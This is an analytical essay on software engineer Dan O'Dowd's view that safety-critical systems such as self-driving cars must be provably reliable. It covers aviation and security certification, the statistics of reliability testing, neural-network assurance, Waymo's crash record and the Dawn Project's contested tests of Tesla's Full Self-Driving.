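# Dan O'Dowd's view of AI and self-driving as a software-safety problem

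## Dan O'Dowd and the engineering standard he applies

Dan O'Dowd is an American software engineer who founded Green Hills Software in 1982. The California company makes operating systems and programming tools for embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as aircraft and cars. Its main product, INTEGRITY, is a real-time operating system, which runs each program on a set schedule so that work finishes before a deadline. Green Hills Software (2004) listed the B-1B and B-52 bombers, the F-16 and F-35 fighters and the Airbus A380 among the aircraft that use it. The business has earned O'Dowd more than $1 billion in profits, according to TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O'Dowd, Elon Musk's least favourite billionaire*.

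O'Dowd was little known outside his trade until 16 January 2022, when he bought a full-page advertisement in the Sunday New York Times to launch the Dawn Project, a campaign he funds himself. The advertisement attacked Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers, brakes and navigates but requires the driver to supervise. It called FSD "the worst software ever sold by a Fortune 500 company", according to Drive Tesla Canada. InsideEVs reported that O'Dowd described himself on the project's website as the world's leading expert in "creating software that never fails and can't be ...".

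In a podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026), O'Dowd named the electric power grid, rather than cars, as his largest worry, because he expects mass starvation within weeks if hackers disable it. He had a practical reason for going after Tesla, since breaking into the grid to expose its weaknesses is a crime, whereas anyone may buy a car and film what it does. Both campaigns, and the advertisements on AI that he ran in 2024, rest on the rule from his trade that the makers of a safety-critical system, one whose failure can kill or injure people, must show that it is reliable before they release it.

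### The case against Linux

O'Dowd applied this rule long before he took up AI. In April 2004 he told a defence-industry forum that Linux, an open-source operating system, should not be used in critical military systems. The Pentagon planned to use it in the Army's Future Combat Systems and in a new family of radios. He feared that foreign intelligence agencies could sabotage Linux by contributing hostile code. He also objected that it lacked two approvals, Level A under the aviation software standard DO-178B and Evaluation Assurance Level 7 (EAL 7) under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security. Linux was then rated EAL 2 and Microsoft Windows EAL 4.

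O'Dowd reasoned that soldiers should get software held to at least the same standard as the Level A software airline passengers get. He gave no figures in the announcement for how often Linux fails. Under his rule, whoever wants to use the software has the burden of proof, and a missing certificate is reason enough to reject it.

### How aviation software earns approval

Under DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012, engineers first determine how a failure in a given piece of software would affect the aircraft, then assign the software a level based on the severity. Verifysoft's *DO-178C Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* lists five levels: A for catastrophic consequences, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none.

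The developers then write requirements, refine them into a design and write code from the design. They keep records that let a reviewer trace any piece of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to its code and tests. At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of this work. Test cases come from the requirements, and tools record which parts of the code the tests exercise. If the tests never reach some part, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

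How thorough the tests must be depends on the level. At Level C they must run every statement, and at Level B they must also make every decision in the program come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program opens a valve only if the pressure is high and the pilot has pressed a button. Three tests are enough to show this, one in which both conditions are true and the valve opens, and two in which only one is true and the valve stays shut.

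All this produces many documents, which the developer submits as evidence. In its circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts DO-178C and calls on developers to satisfy every objective for the assigned level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* is the European equivalent. Certification in this sense is an authority's finding that people built and checked a product to a set standard.

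### The security levels and INTEGRITY's certificates

The Common Criteria has seven levels, EAL1 to EAL7. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), evaluators demand more design evidence and examine the product more closely at higher levels, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) takes part from EAL5 upwards. Rob Dobry of the NSA told a Green Hills conference that EAL4, the level of most popular operating systems, covers only inadvertent attacks, and he called such software "certifiably hackable", according to Control Engineering's *Embedded*.

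Green Hills put a special version, INTEGRITY-178B, through this process. It is a separation kernel, a core program that divides one computer into partitions and lets them exchange data only along routes the system's designer has configured. A fault or break-in in one partition should stay there. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), the US government's evaluation scheme, issued two certificates. The details below come from two NIAP reports, *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) and *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011). Details of the update between the two certificates come from *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*, an entry in the public sec-certs database.

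| Date | Decision | Software version | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2008 | First certificate | IN-ICR750-0101-GH01_Rel | Compact PCI card CPN 944-2021-021, PowerPC 750CXe processor |
| 31 July 2009 | Maintenance update to the first certificate | IN-ISP448-0100-SK_LMFWPCD2_Rel | F-35 processor card 437140-007, PowerPC 7448 processor |
| 31 January 2011 | Second certificate | IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel | Same card and processor as in 2008 |

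Green Hills advertises the result as EAL 6+, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) carries that label. But according to both validation reports, the product "doesn't technically satisfy" any EAL, because some of its requirements were standard and others were specially written. It instead met a grade called High Robustness. The examination was still severe. In August 2008 an NSA team attacked the system, partly with tools it had built itself, and judged it resistant to highly capable attackers.

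The evaluated product was small, however. It had no file system, no user logins and no device drivers running with full privileges, and the evaluators assumed that everyone with power over its security was trustworthy. When O'Dowd demanded EAL 7 of Linux in 2004, no operating system had been certified above EAL5+, as Green Hills Software (2005) confirmed while its own evaluation was under way. O'Dowd could answer that commercial vendors had at least committed themselves to EAL 7, but he was holding a free competitor to a standard that his own product had not met and, according to the certificates above, did not later meet.

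Green Hills Software says it received its first DO-178B Level A safety approval in 2002 and has produced more than 80 certification packages for customers, covering over 30 kinds of processor. It repeats the verification work for each programme and its hardware, so a Level A approval applies to a particular installation, much as a Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version.

### What "provably reliable" can mean

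An engineer who calls software provably reliable may mean that its developers followed a demanding process and that an authority checked the evidence. INTEGRITY-178B meets that description for the configurations named. This is a good reason to expect few defects, but it cannot prove that none remain.

Formal verification is stronger and narrower: a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. INTEGRITY-178B has some of this too. Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, an account from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, sets out what the analysts proved. They treated the kernel as a machine that turns one state of memory into the next. They drew up a graph listing, for each element of memory, which other elements may influence its next value. Then they defined a second machine, system*, which computes every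 element from only those inputs that the graph allows, and proved with a theorem-proving program that

system(state) = system*(graph, state).

If the two machines always agree, the graph omits no flow of information. A graph in which everything may influence everything would also pass, so the theorem is more informative when the graph allows fewer influences.

The proof applies to a model of the kernel, which people compared with the real C code by hand. It excludes the layer that interacts with the hardware, which reviewers examined manually, function by function. The proof covers only separation between partitions, so it would still hold if an application inside a partition computed the wrong answer.

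The remaining sense is statistical. Testers run the system in realistic conditions and count the failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, testers need this chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. For catastrophic failures in airliners, regulators set a limit on the order of one in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on a single machine.

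Nobody can run that test before release, which is a large part of why aviation relies on process. Green Hills Software's *Position Paper on Standards and Guidelines to Enhance Software Supply Chain Security* (2021) links the DO-178B levels to "tolerable failure rates", but such rates are used in the safety assessment of whole aircraft systems, and DO-178 assigns no failure rate to software. Green Hills includes no measured failure rate for INTEGRITY in its certification record. INTEGRITY has presumably accumulated many operating hours over two decades of flying, so the data for a decent estimate may exist. O'Dowd bases the case for his products mainly on the first sense and partly on the second.

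### How O'Dowd says he builds software

O'Dowd talks more about working habits than about certificates. He told TWiT that Green Hills spends thousands of dollars on each line of code and that he has read some pieces of code a hundred times. The company's programmers write in a restricted form of C, which forbids operations whose results standard C leaves undefined. It also forbids memcpy, a common function that copies a block of memory and can overwrite neighbouring data if the programmer gets the size wrong. Exceptions are sometimes granted, but anyone who wants one must show O'Dowd and five or six others in a meeting that the use is both safe and necessary.

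O'Dowd uses race conditions to explain why he distrusts testing. In a race condition, two parts of a program store a value in the same place, and the value that remains depends on the order in which they finish. In his example, the order is right 999,999 times in a million and goes wrong only in an Alaskan winter at 50 below zero, so no amount of laboratory testing will reveal the fault. He says his engineers find races that have never yet gone wrong by searching a running program's logs for stores so close together that either could have come first. He will not use AI to write this kind of code because he finds AI too erratic, and he objects to trained software in safety-critical systems generally.

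Part of this has outside support. NIAP reported that the developer's automated tests traced back to requirements and covered every instruction and branch. The cost per line is O'Dowd's own figure, but it is not absurd for the field. At the conference where Dobry spoke, a Northrop Grumman engineer put testing at 90% of the cost of mission-critical software. O'Dowd's further claim that nobody else in the world studies errors and their prevention systematically is much harder to believe.

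### Software that "never fails and can't be hacked"

In 2020 Richard Jaenicke, a marketing director at Green Hills, gave the best evidence for the slogan when he told Aviation Today that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities had no entry for INTEGRITY-178. That is a fine record, but few independent researchers can get hold of the software, and the owners of the systems that run it have reason to keep quiet about flaws.

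Ordinary INTEGRITY has done less well. NVD's *CVE-2019-7713* (2019) describes a memory-corruption flaw in a remote-login program running on INTEGRITY 5.0.4. More seriously, CISA's *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)*, a US government advisory, lists INTEGRITY versions from 2003 to 2006 among the products affected by flaws in IPnet, which is networking software. The worst scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could let a remote attacker run code of their choosing. SecurityWeek reported that researchers had confirmed the impact on wireless access points that ran INTEGRITY.

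The faulty code in both cases came from an outside supplier, Interpeak, and Green Hills described IPnet as a third-party add-on. It is fair to distinguish the add-on from the kernel, and the flaws support O'Dowd's warnings about importing other people's software. But customers depend on the whole product, and attackers can target any part of it.

The NSA moved towards the same view. In 2011 it retired the set of requirements behind the INTEGRITY-178B certificates, and NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites trouble with maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity on complex commodity platforms. The agency still recommended separation kernels as a design, but it would stop certifying operating systems on their own and instead examine the evidence for a whole system in its setting. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, a German competitor of Green Hills, argued that flaws discovered since 2011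 therefore stay uncorrected in the certified versions. Jaenicke conceded that this was "technically correct" but called it irrelevant because Green Hills supplies customers with updated code and new evidence.

Other specialists reject the slogan in principle. Brad Templeton (2022), a writer on self-driving cars, collected their objections in *Dan O'Dowd is the billionaire who says our cars & infrastructure are horribly vulnerable*. Moshe Shlisel, who runs the car-security company GuardKnox and has worked on fighter-jet software, respects Green Hills and works with it, but he calls unhackable software "a contradiction in terms" and wants engineers to design systems assuming that attackers will get in. Mark Miller, chief scientist at the software company Agoric, argues that anyone who relies on a complex system must trust other people with its security, and can check them fully only by knowing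 as much as they do. He thinks people can manage this problem but never eliminate it.

O'Dowd replies that this "standard wisdom" is mistaken, and that experts who think perfect security is impossible have stopped looking for it. That may be true of some, but it only explains how the experts could be wrong and doesn't show that they are. O'Dowd says that secrecy keeps him from producing his best evidence, the military systems themselves.

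The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of system. A small kernel with a fixed job may well come close to having no exploitable flaws. Shlisel and Miller are talking about large systems with many suppliers and users, where O'Dowd's examples support him less. He offered Templeton a secure telephone as proof of his methods, but it only makes calls and sends messages, and he expects its owners to carry an ordinary smartphone as well. Military commanders can order people to follow security procedures, but the public tends to buy whatever is easiest to use and falls for tricks, which Templeton says cause more breaches than software flaws do. Green Hills used milder wording in its 2021 paper to the government, writing of software that should "approach a vulnerability-free state".

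### The charge of commercial interest

O'Dowd sells the kind of software he wants others to be required to use. Carscoops noted after the 2022 advertisement that his company, Green Hills, builds competing automotive software and had contributed to BMW's iX electric car. The Dawn Project is not a non-profit; it planned to charge for services, and Green Hills may gain business from it. O'Dowd had a similar commercial interest in 2004, when Linux was a cheap alternative to INTEGRITY.

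Templeton thought a non-profit would have looked better, but after talking with O'Dowd at length he concluded that the campaign was "not even remotely" a scheme to raise revenue, since there are better ways to do that. O'Dowd's long consistency fits that judgement. Even if he is sincere, he has a financial interest, because a regulator that adopted his standard would enlarge the market for his products. People who do not sell his software therefore need to check his claims about it. Green Hills asked for this kind of check in 2021, when it urged the government not to give vendors the final say in evaluating critical systems.

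## Why he rejects neural networks in safety-critical systems

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training process adjusts, not from rules that a person writes. Almost every developer of self-driving cars uses networks for something, if only to recognise obstacles in camera images. O'Dowd wants them out of safety-critical systems altogether. Templeton reported his reasons in 2022, mostly in paraphrase, and they amount to this argument:

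1. Developers must show that a safety-critical system is safe before they release it.
2. They can show this only through a design that people can inspect, or through testing.
3. A trained network has no design of that kind.
4. Testing cannot reach the reliability that such systems need.
5. Regulators should therefore bar networks from critical uses.

### What retraining fixes

When conventional code fails, an engineer can usually find the lines responsible, change them and trace the change to a requirement. A neural network has no comparable lines to read. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, explains why. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. Researchers can see that the trained network picks out useful features of an image, but not exactly how it defines them, so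 they cannot search inside it for gaps.

O'Dowd complains that developers fix a neural network by feeding it more data until it stops making a given mistake. If a car fails to recognise a stopped school bus at dusk, for example, the developers add pictures of buses at dusk and retrain the network. They can then replay the original recording and confirm that the car stops. They have good reason to expect it to stop in similar scenes too, but no guarantee that it will stop for a bus in fog. Even a network that makes no errors on its training data may fail on new images, and theorists' statistical limits on those failures depend on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Retraining can also disrupt behaviour that used to be correct, so the developers must recheck it.

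Mary Cummings, an automation specialist who had advised the US road-safety regulator, described a March 2023 crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. A car from the robotaxi company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's model had estimated where the bus ended using the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had discarded correct readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Cruise could add articulated buses to its data, but nobody could have listed the other vehicles its model would get wrong.

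Conventional programs also behave in ways their authors did not expect, and fixing one part can break another. Still, O'Dowd is right that a reviewer can check a code change in a way that nobody can yet check a retrained network.

### How many miles testing would take

That leaves testing. The earlier rule for hours without a failure also applies to miles. After n miles without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate per mile is below 3/n.

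Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so to match them a car would need

n = 3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. The miles must also resemble the car's eventual use, with the same mix of roads, weather and hazards.

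By the same rule, showing that software meets aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing life-critical software to that level is infeasible. At 30 miles an hour, human drivers have roughly one death in three million hours, so the aviation target is about 300 times stricter. O'Dowd's claim about testing is correct if cars must meet that target. If they need only beat human drivers, a large fleet can gather enough miles, but it has to go into service first.

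In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Strigini (2025) distinguished two questions. Kalra and Paddock asked what test-driving can establish before cars are allowed onto the roads in large numbers. The other question is whether a fleet already operating at scale has proved safe enough, which is easier to answer with statistics.

### Why an update weakens the evidence

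The calculation also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini noted in a message that Jones (2025) quoted in the same discussion. Suppose a company's cars have driven 270 million miles without a death, and the company then installs a new version, which drives 10 million miles without one. Based on those 10 million miles alone, the new version might still cause up to 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

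Miles driven before a software change are still useful evidence if engineers can argue that the change did not make the car more dangerous. With conventional software, they can sometimes do this by showing which parts the change affects. Retraining may alter numbers throughout a neural network, so engineers depend much more on new tests, usually in simulation. They choose a set of difficult situations and run the new version through them, which is far quicker than accumulating miles. But according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025), this method still lacks a sound statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and estimating how much risk remains.

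### What assurance specialists conclude

Recent work on assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use, supports much of O'Dowd's diagnosis. The National Academies note that a 5% error rate is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems may need failure rates below one in a billion. They call this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because the ImageNet figure counts errors per image, while a car records the same pedestrian in many images and through several sensors. But these differences do little to close so large a gap.

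Established methods of checking software begin from a specification. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, developers must trace code to requirements, which nobody can do for the individual numbers in a neural network. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees for the essential properties of a car's autopilot.

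Others propose different remedies from O'Dowd's. The National Academies want machine-learning researchers and safety engineers to reconcile their methods, and designers to build systems that cope with uncertain perception, for instance by slowing down near something unfamiliar. Carchidi's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026) proposes spending $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. The National Academies are less enthusiastic about that approach because such systems have worked mainly in simulated environments and struggle with new tasks. Cummings criticizes the failures of neural networks as severely as O'Dowd does, but she called it "irresponsible" to demand a ban or even a pause and asked for stronger regulators instead.

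O'Dowd's reasoning has a gap, because a system can contain a neural network without depending on it for everything. Engineers can have the network generate a path and a small conventional program reject any path that would hit a detected object. They then need to verify only the small program. But if that program gets object locations from a network that has missed a pedestrian, it will approve a path through the pedestrian. Lidar and radar reduce this risk because they measure distance directly. This arrangement does not supply the proof O'Dowd wants, but it makes a blanket ban harder to justify.

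### The explainable system or the safer one

Templeton likes to ask people to choose between a system that people can explain and an opaque one that is twice as safe in testing. Many, including O'Dowd, choose the explainable system.

If the explainable car merely matched the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the opaque car halved it, choosing the explainable one would mean about 545 more deaths in every 100 billion miles. O'Dowd's best defence is to doubt that the opaque car would be as safe on the road as it was in tests. The tests may have missed the conditions that matter. Attackers may also find inputs that cause the network to make mistakes. Researchers have made one label a school bus as an ostrich by changing the picture in ways no person would notice. Engineers may also be able to improve the explainable car, because they understand it, until it is safer than the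 opaque one.

These are good reasons to test the opaque car for longer, but they are weaker if its advantage lasts through years of ordinary driving. Being able to explain a car's behavior also doesn't make the car safe, since an engineer may know exactly why it fails to see cyclists and still be unable to fix it.

Human drivers are opaque too, and states license them after a short test. O'Dowd could reply that people make their mistakes separately, while one flaw in a fleet's software affects every car at once. Carchidi gives an example from December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and some driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on.

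### O'Dowd's own design

In 2022 O'Dowd proposed using his methods for writing reliable code to build self-driving cars from classical algorithms, which are rules and calculations that programmers write themselves. The cars would exchange data with one another and with sensors in the road, which could reduce their need for the recognition that other developers use neural networks for. For example, a car would not need to identify a red light in an image if the light transmitted its state.

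According to Templeton, developers commonly took this approach early on and have largely abandoned it. A car that relies on messages needs equipment outside its maker's control to send accurate and truthful ones. The system is also of little use until many cars and roads have it, so nobody has much reason to install it first. Every radio link gives attackers another way in, though O'Dowd believes his methods can secure the links. Templeton's best objection is that deer, which figure in about a sixth of insurance claims, have no transponders. A car must therefore drive extremely well using only its own sensors, and the messages add little once it does.

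The rest of the design depends on handwritten programs to recognize what is in camera images. In an interview with Jacobsen, *Dan O'Dowd on Lies, a Hitler Salute*, O'Dowd said a "Do Not Enter" sign should be easy to program, because it simply means "don't go here". The rule is easy to program, but finding the sign in an image when it is tilted, dirty or half hidden is much harder. Neural networks took over that kind of work after 2012, when one called AlexNet far outperformed all earlier methods at classifying images. O'Dowd's design seems weakest here, because it gives up the technique that made much of modern computer vision possible.

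### How much Waymo relies on networks

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, runs driverless taxis. Its paper *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that combines camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car. One component, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The cars run smaller models trained to imitate the large one, and a separate layer checks the paths these models propose.

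Waymo also improves its cars in much the way O'Dowd criticised. Software flags poor driving, and Waymo generates examples of better behaviour to use as new training data. It then tests the retrained system in simulation and releases it after a safety review.

Waymo shares some of O'Dowd's worry about opacity. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), it warns that "you can't build trust with a black box" and criticises designs in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Waymo did not name Tesla, but Lambert took this as aimed at the company in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026). Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, also said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models produce falsehoods and that a car has no refresh button.

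Waymo has moved towards fewer and larger networks. Its checking layer compares each path with fixed limits from physics and traffic law, but that layer is itself AI-based, not the small, fully inspectable program that would resolve O'Dowd's objection.

### Waymo's crash record

On 24 September 2026 Waymo published results for more than 270 million driverless miles, driven up to the end of June in five metropolitan areas. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. For the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo gives these rates:

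| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the federal regulator. It takes its figures for human drivers from police records and mileage data for the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or those that set off airbags, which probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo.

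The comparison has limits, several of which Waymo acknowledges. It does not adjust for time of day, though crash rates tend to be higher late at night. The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so it does not show how Waymo compares with a careful driver in a new car. Waymo's advantage varies by city, from 62% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco.

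Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. *Autonomously Unsafe* (2026), a podcast from the US consumer group Center for Auto Safety, relayed complaints that Waymo's statistics rely on outdated configurations and leave out pedestrians and cyclists. The first complaint is fair, because the total mixes miles from successive versions of the software. The second is wrong, because Waymo lists both groups and reports large reductions for each.

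CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) argued that about 100 million miles was too few to trust the trend. That looks too cautious for injuries. The March figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 50, a difference that chance alone could not plausibly explain. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, and even 270 million miles without a death would only put the upper limit on the death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the human average.

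The human benchmark also excludes freeways, where Waymo has since had problems. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

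Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department found Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite corrective actions. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The California freeway halt was Waymo's second in the state that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

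The repeated incursions are the kind of failure one would expect if O'Dowd's argument is right, because a known mistake returned after an attempted repair. However, it is unclear whether the corrective actions involved retraining or whether a neural network caused the errors. The restriction does not invalidate the record on city streets, but it is a reason not to assume similar results on other roads.

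### Has O'Dowd changed his mind?

O'Dowd had praised Waymo well before these events. In the Jacobsen interview, which its references date to early 2025, he said that Waymo had achieved what Tesla only promised and that no one had been hurt. This was too generous, since Waymo's own data include about 156 injury crashes by March 2026.

He was more measured with TechFinitive. That interview is undated but probably took place in 2026, since it was online by 3 August 2026 and places the start of the Dawn Project five years earlier. He said that Waymo's cars "aren't perfect" but had cut accidents by 80% and were "in fact safer than a human driver". He attributed this to multiple cameras and lidars, careful design and long testing with professional drivers. He did not mention in either interview that neural networks drive the cars.

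O'Dowd may have changed his view of neural networks, but he retracted nothing in either interview, and in 2026 he still told TWiT that AI was too erratic to write safety-critical code. He may still object to neural networks in general but have decided to fight only Tesla, which he regards as the worst offender. Or he may be holding Tesla to a stricter standard than Waymo, and his statements don't show which explanation is correct.

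In 2022, O'Dowd argued that testing could not prove a system reliable, and he preferred an explainable system to an opaque one that tested twice as safe. He now accepts Waymo's crash statistics as evidence that an opaque system is safer than a person, which conflicts with his earlier argument. Waymo gathered those statistics on public roads after putting its cars into service. The company also says that a driving system matures only when it has sole responsibility for the car, which is hard to reconcile with a demand for proof before release.

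O'Dowd could make his position consistent by accepting neural networks when the developer adds redundant sensors and independent checks, tests for years with trained drivers, and then publishes a good record. His case against Tesla would then depend on how FSD drives and how Tesla tests it, and no longer on its use of neural networks.

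## What his Tesla tests show, and who should answer for failures

O'Dowd's 2022 newspaper advertisement against FSD relied on a count of errors in other people's videos. The Dawn Project's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022) describes the method. Staff found 54 YouTube videos of customers driving with FSD Beta, then the test version, and graded 21 of them, a little over seven hours in all. They used the marking scheme of California's driving test, which a learner fails for a single critical error, such as disobeying a traffic sign or forcing another driver to take evasive action.

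In the 15 videos of version 10, the graders counted 34 critical errors in 4 hours 51 minutes, or one every 8 minutes 34 seconds. They also counted eight moments, one every 36 minutes, when the car would almost certainly have hit something if the driver had not stepped in.

Eleven of the 15 videos contained a critical error, and the other four all ran for less than eleven minutes. No trained driving instructor did the grading, and drivers choose which videos to post, but it is still hard to believe that this software could have driven safely alone. The Dawn Project put the rate of likely collisions at 8,506 or 26,546 times the human crash rate, depending on the source for human crashes. That compares likely collisions that a supervising driver prevented with crashes that happened. The rate is also based on only eight likely collisions, so even if the videos were a random sample, the true average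 time between them could be anywhere from about 18 to 84 minutes.

The advertisement demanded that Tesla take FSD off the road until it had 1,000 times fewer critical malfunctions, according to *Tesla "Full Self Driving" Beta 10.9*, a forum post that quotes it. That would be one critical malfunction every 143 hours, or about every 4,300 miles at 30 miles an hour. Engineers in O'Dowd's field aim for a far stricter standard of one failure in a billion hours.

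FSD has come much closer to that figure. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of data that Tesla owners submit, estimates that version 14 goes roughly 1,500 to 2,000 miles between critical disengagements, when a driver takes over to avoid danger. Owners who log their drives are not a random sample, and a disengagement is not the same as a critical error on a driving test. But Americans have about one recorded crash per 483,000 miles. If even one in 240 of those takeovers prevented a crash, FSD without a driver would still crash more often than people do.

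### The 2022 mannequin runs

In August 2022 the Dawn Project released an advertisement in which a Tesla ran into child-sized mannequins. The team set up a 120-yard lane of cones at a racetrack in Rosamond, California, and placed a mannequin at the far end. A professional driver brought the car to 40 miles an hour, switched on FSD Beta 10.12.2 as the car entered the lane, and then did not touch the wheel or pedals. According to the published results, the car hit the mannequin in all three runs, at 24 to 27 miles an hour.

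Electrek's *Tesla self-driving smear campaign releases 'test'* argued that FSD had never been on. In the advertisement, the line showing the car's planned path stayed grey, and the active-steering icon did not appear. The driver swore in an affidavit that he believed FSD was active, but the supporting screenshot showed only the agreement that owners accept in the settings menu.

The Dawn Project then released more footage, and both John (2022), in *Raw footage shows Tesla FSD Beta was active*, and Electrek accepted that the software had been running. But Electrek found that in the first run the car told the driver to take the wheel well before the impact and hit the mannequin at under 20 miles an hour, which matches none of the published speeds. Electrek concluded that the Dawn Project was manipulating its results. Carelessness could also explain the mismatch, but either way the published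 account is unreliable. The advertisement's description also claimed that FSD did not "even slow down", although its own figures had the car slowing from 40 miles an hour to 27 or less.

Tesla accused O'Dowd of defamation in a cease-and-desist letter, which Teslarati published. Tesla owners also ran their own tests, which Teslarati presented as debunking the claim that FSD does not stop for children. An owner's test in which the car stops disproves the general claim that the software hits any child in plain view, but it does not disprove a collision in a lane of cones, because the scenes differ.

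The Dawn Project got better evidence in 2023 from Ross Gerber, a Tesla supporter and major investor in the company, who offered to show O'Dowd that the project's findings were wrong. The car ran a stop sign while Gerber was supervising it, The Dawn Project announced. Gerber had reason to want the drive to go well, so he is unlikely to have staged the error.

### The Austin school-bus test

On 12 June 2025 the Dawn Project parked a school bus on a street in Austin, Texas, with its stop sign out and red lights flashing. As a Model Y running FSD 13.2.9 approached, the team pulled a child-sized mannequin into its path. According to The Dawn Project (2026), the car illegally passed the bus and hit the mannequin in eight consecutive runs, without braking or alerting the driver. In NewsNation's *Safety concerns emerge as Tesla robotaxis prepare for launch*, a reporter at the event counted six failures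 in six runs. Nobody has explained why the counts differ, but the car failed every run in both.

O'Dowd told NewsNation that Teslas "don't understand what a bus is", but the test cannot establish that. Jalopnik's *Tesla Running So-Called 'Full Self-Driving' Software Splatters 'Child' In School Bus Test* noted that the system had detected the mannequin and classed it as a pedestrian, so at least part of the fault lay in how the car responded. Even if the team pulled the mannequin out too late for any car to stop, as a critic could object, that would not excuse the car, which should already have stopped for the bus.

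Eight failures in eight runs are enough to be 95% confident that the car fails more than about 69% of the time in that scene. Six in six would put the limit at 61%. To get from there to a crash rate, one needs two more numbers:

crashes per mile = such scenes per mile × chance that the software fails × chance that the driver does not step in.

The Austin test measured only how the car behaved in one scene. The team chose the scene, so the test doesn't show how often drivers meet it, and the driver let the car go on, so it doesn't show how often drivers would intervene. The results do establish a serious and repeatable defect, which is enough for O'Dowd to argue that Tesla should have fixed it before release.

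Other evidence supports this. A reporter for the Santa Barbara Independent rode along in 2025 and saw the car pass a staged bus, run over a mannequin and turn left into oncoming traffic. Carrier Management (2026) carried interviews with a former engineer on Tesla's self-driving software and nine people who had labelled driving footage for the company. They said the software had still struggled in recent months to stop for school buses and avoid emergency vehicles. Unlike the Dawn Project's staff, they had watched Tesla's own recordings.

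The Dawn Project does not seem to have staged a comparable test in 2026. GlobeNewswire's *Latest News and Press Releases* lists its earlier work, including trials of version 13 in February 2025 and a driving test with a professional instructor, which FSD failed. The only 2026 release listed there announces an April report to Congress, which relies on the Austin runs. O'Dowd told TechFinitive that FSD had failed a California driving test four times, but gave no dates or versions.

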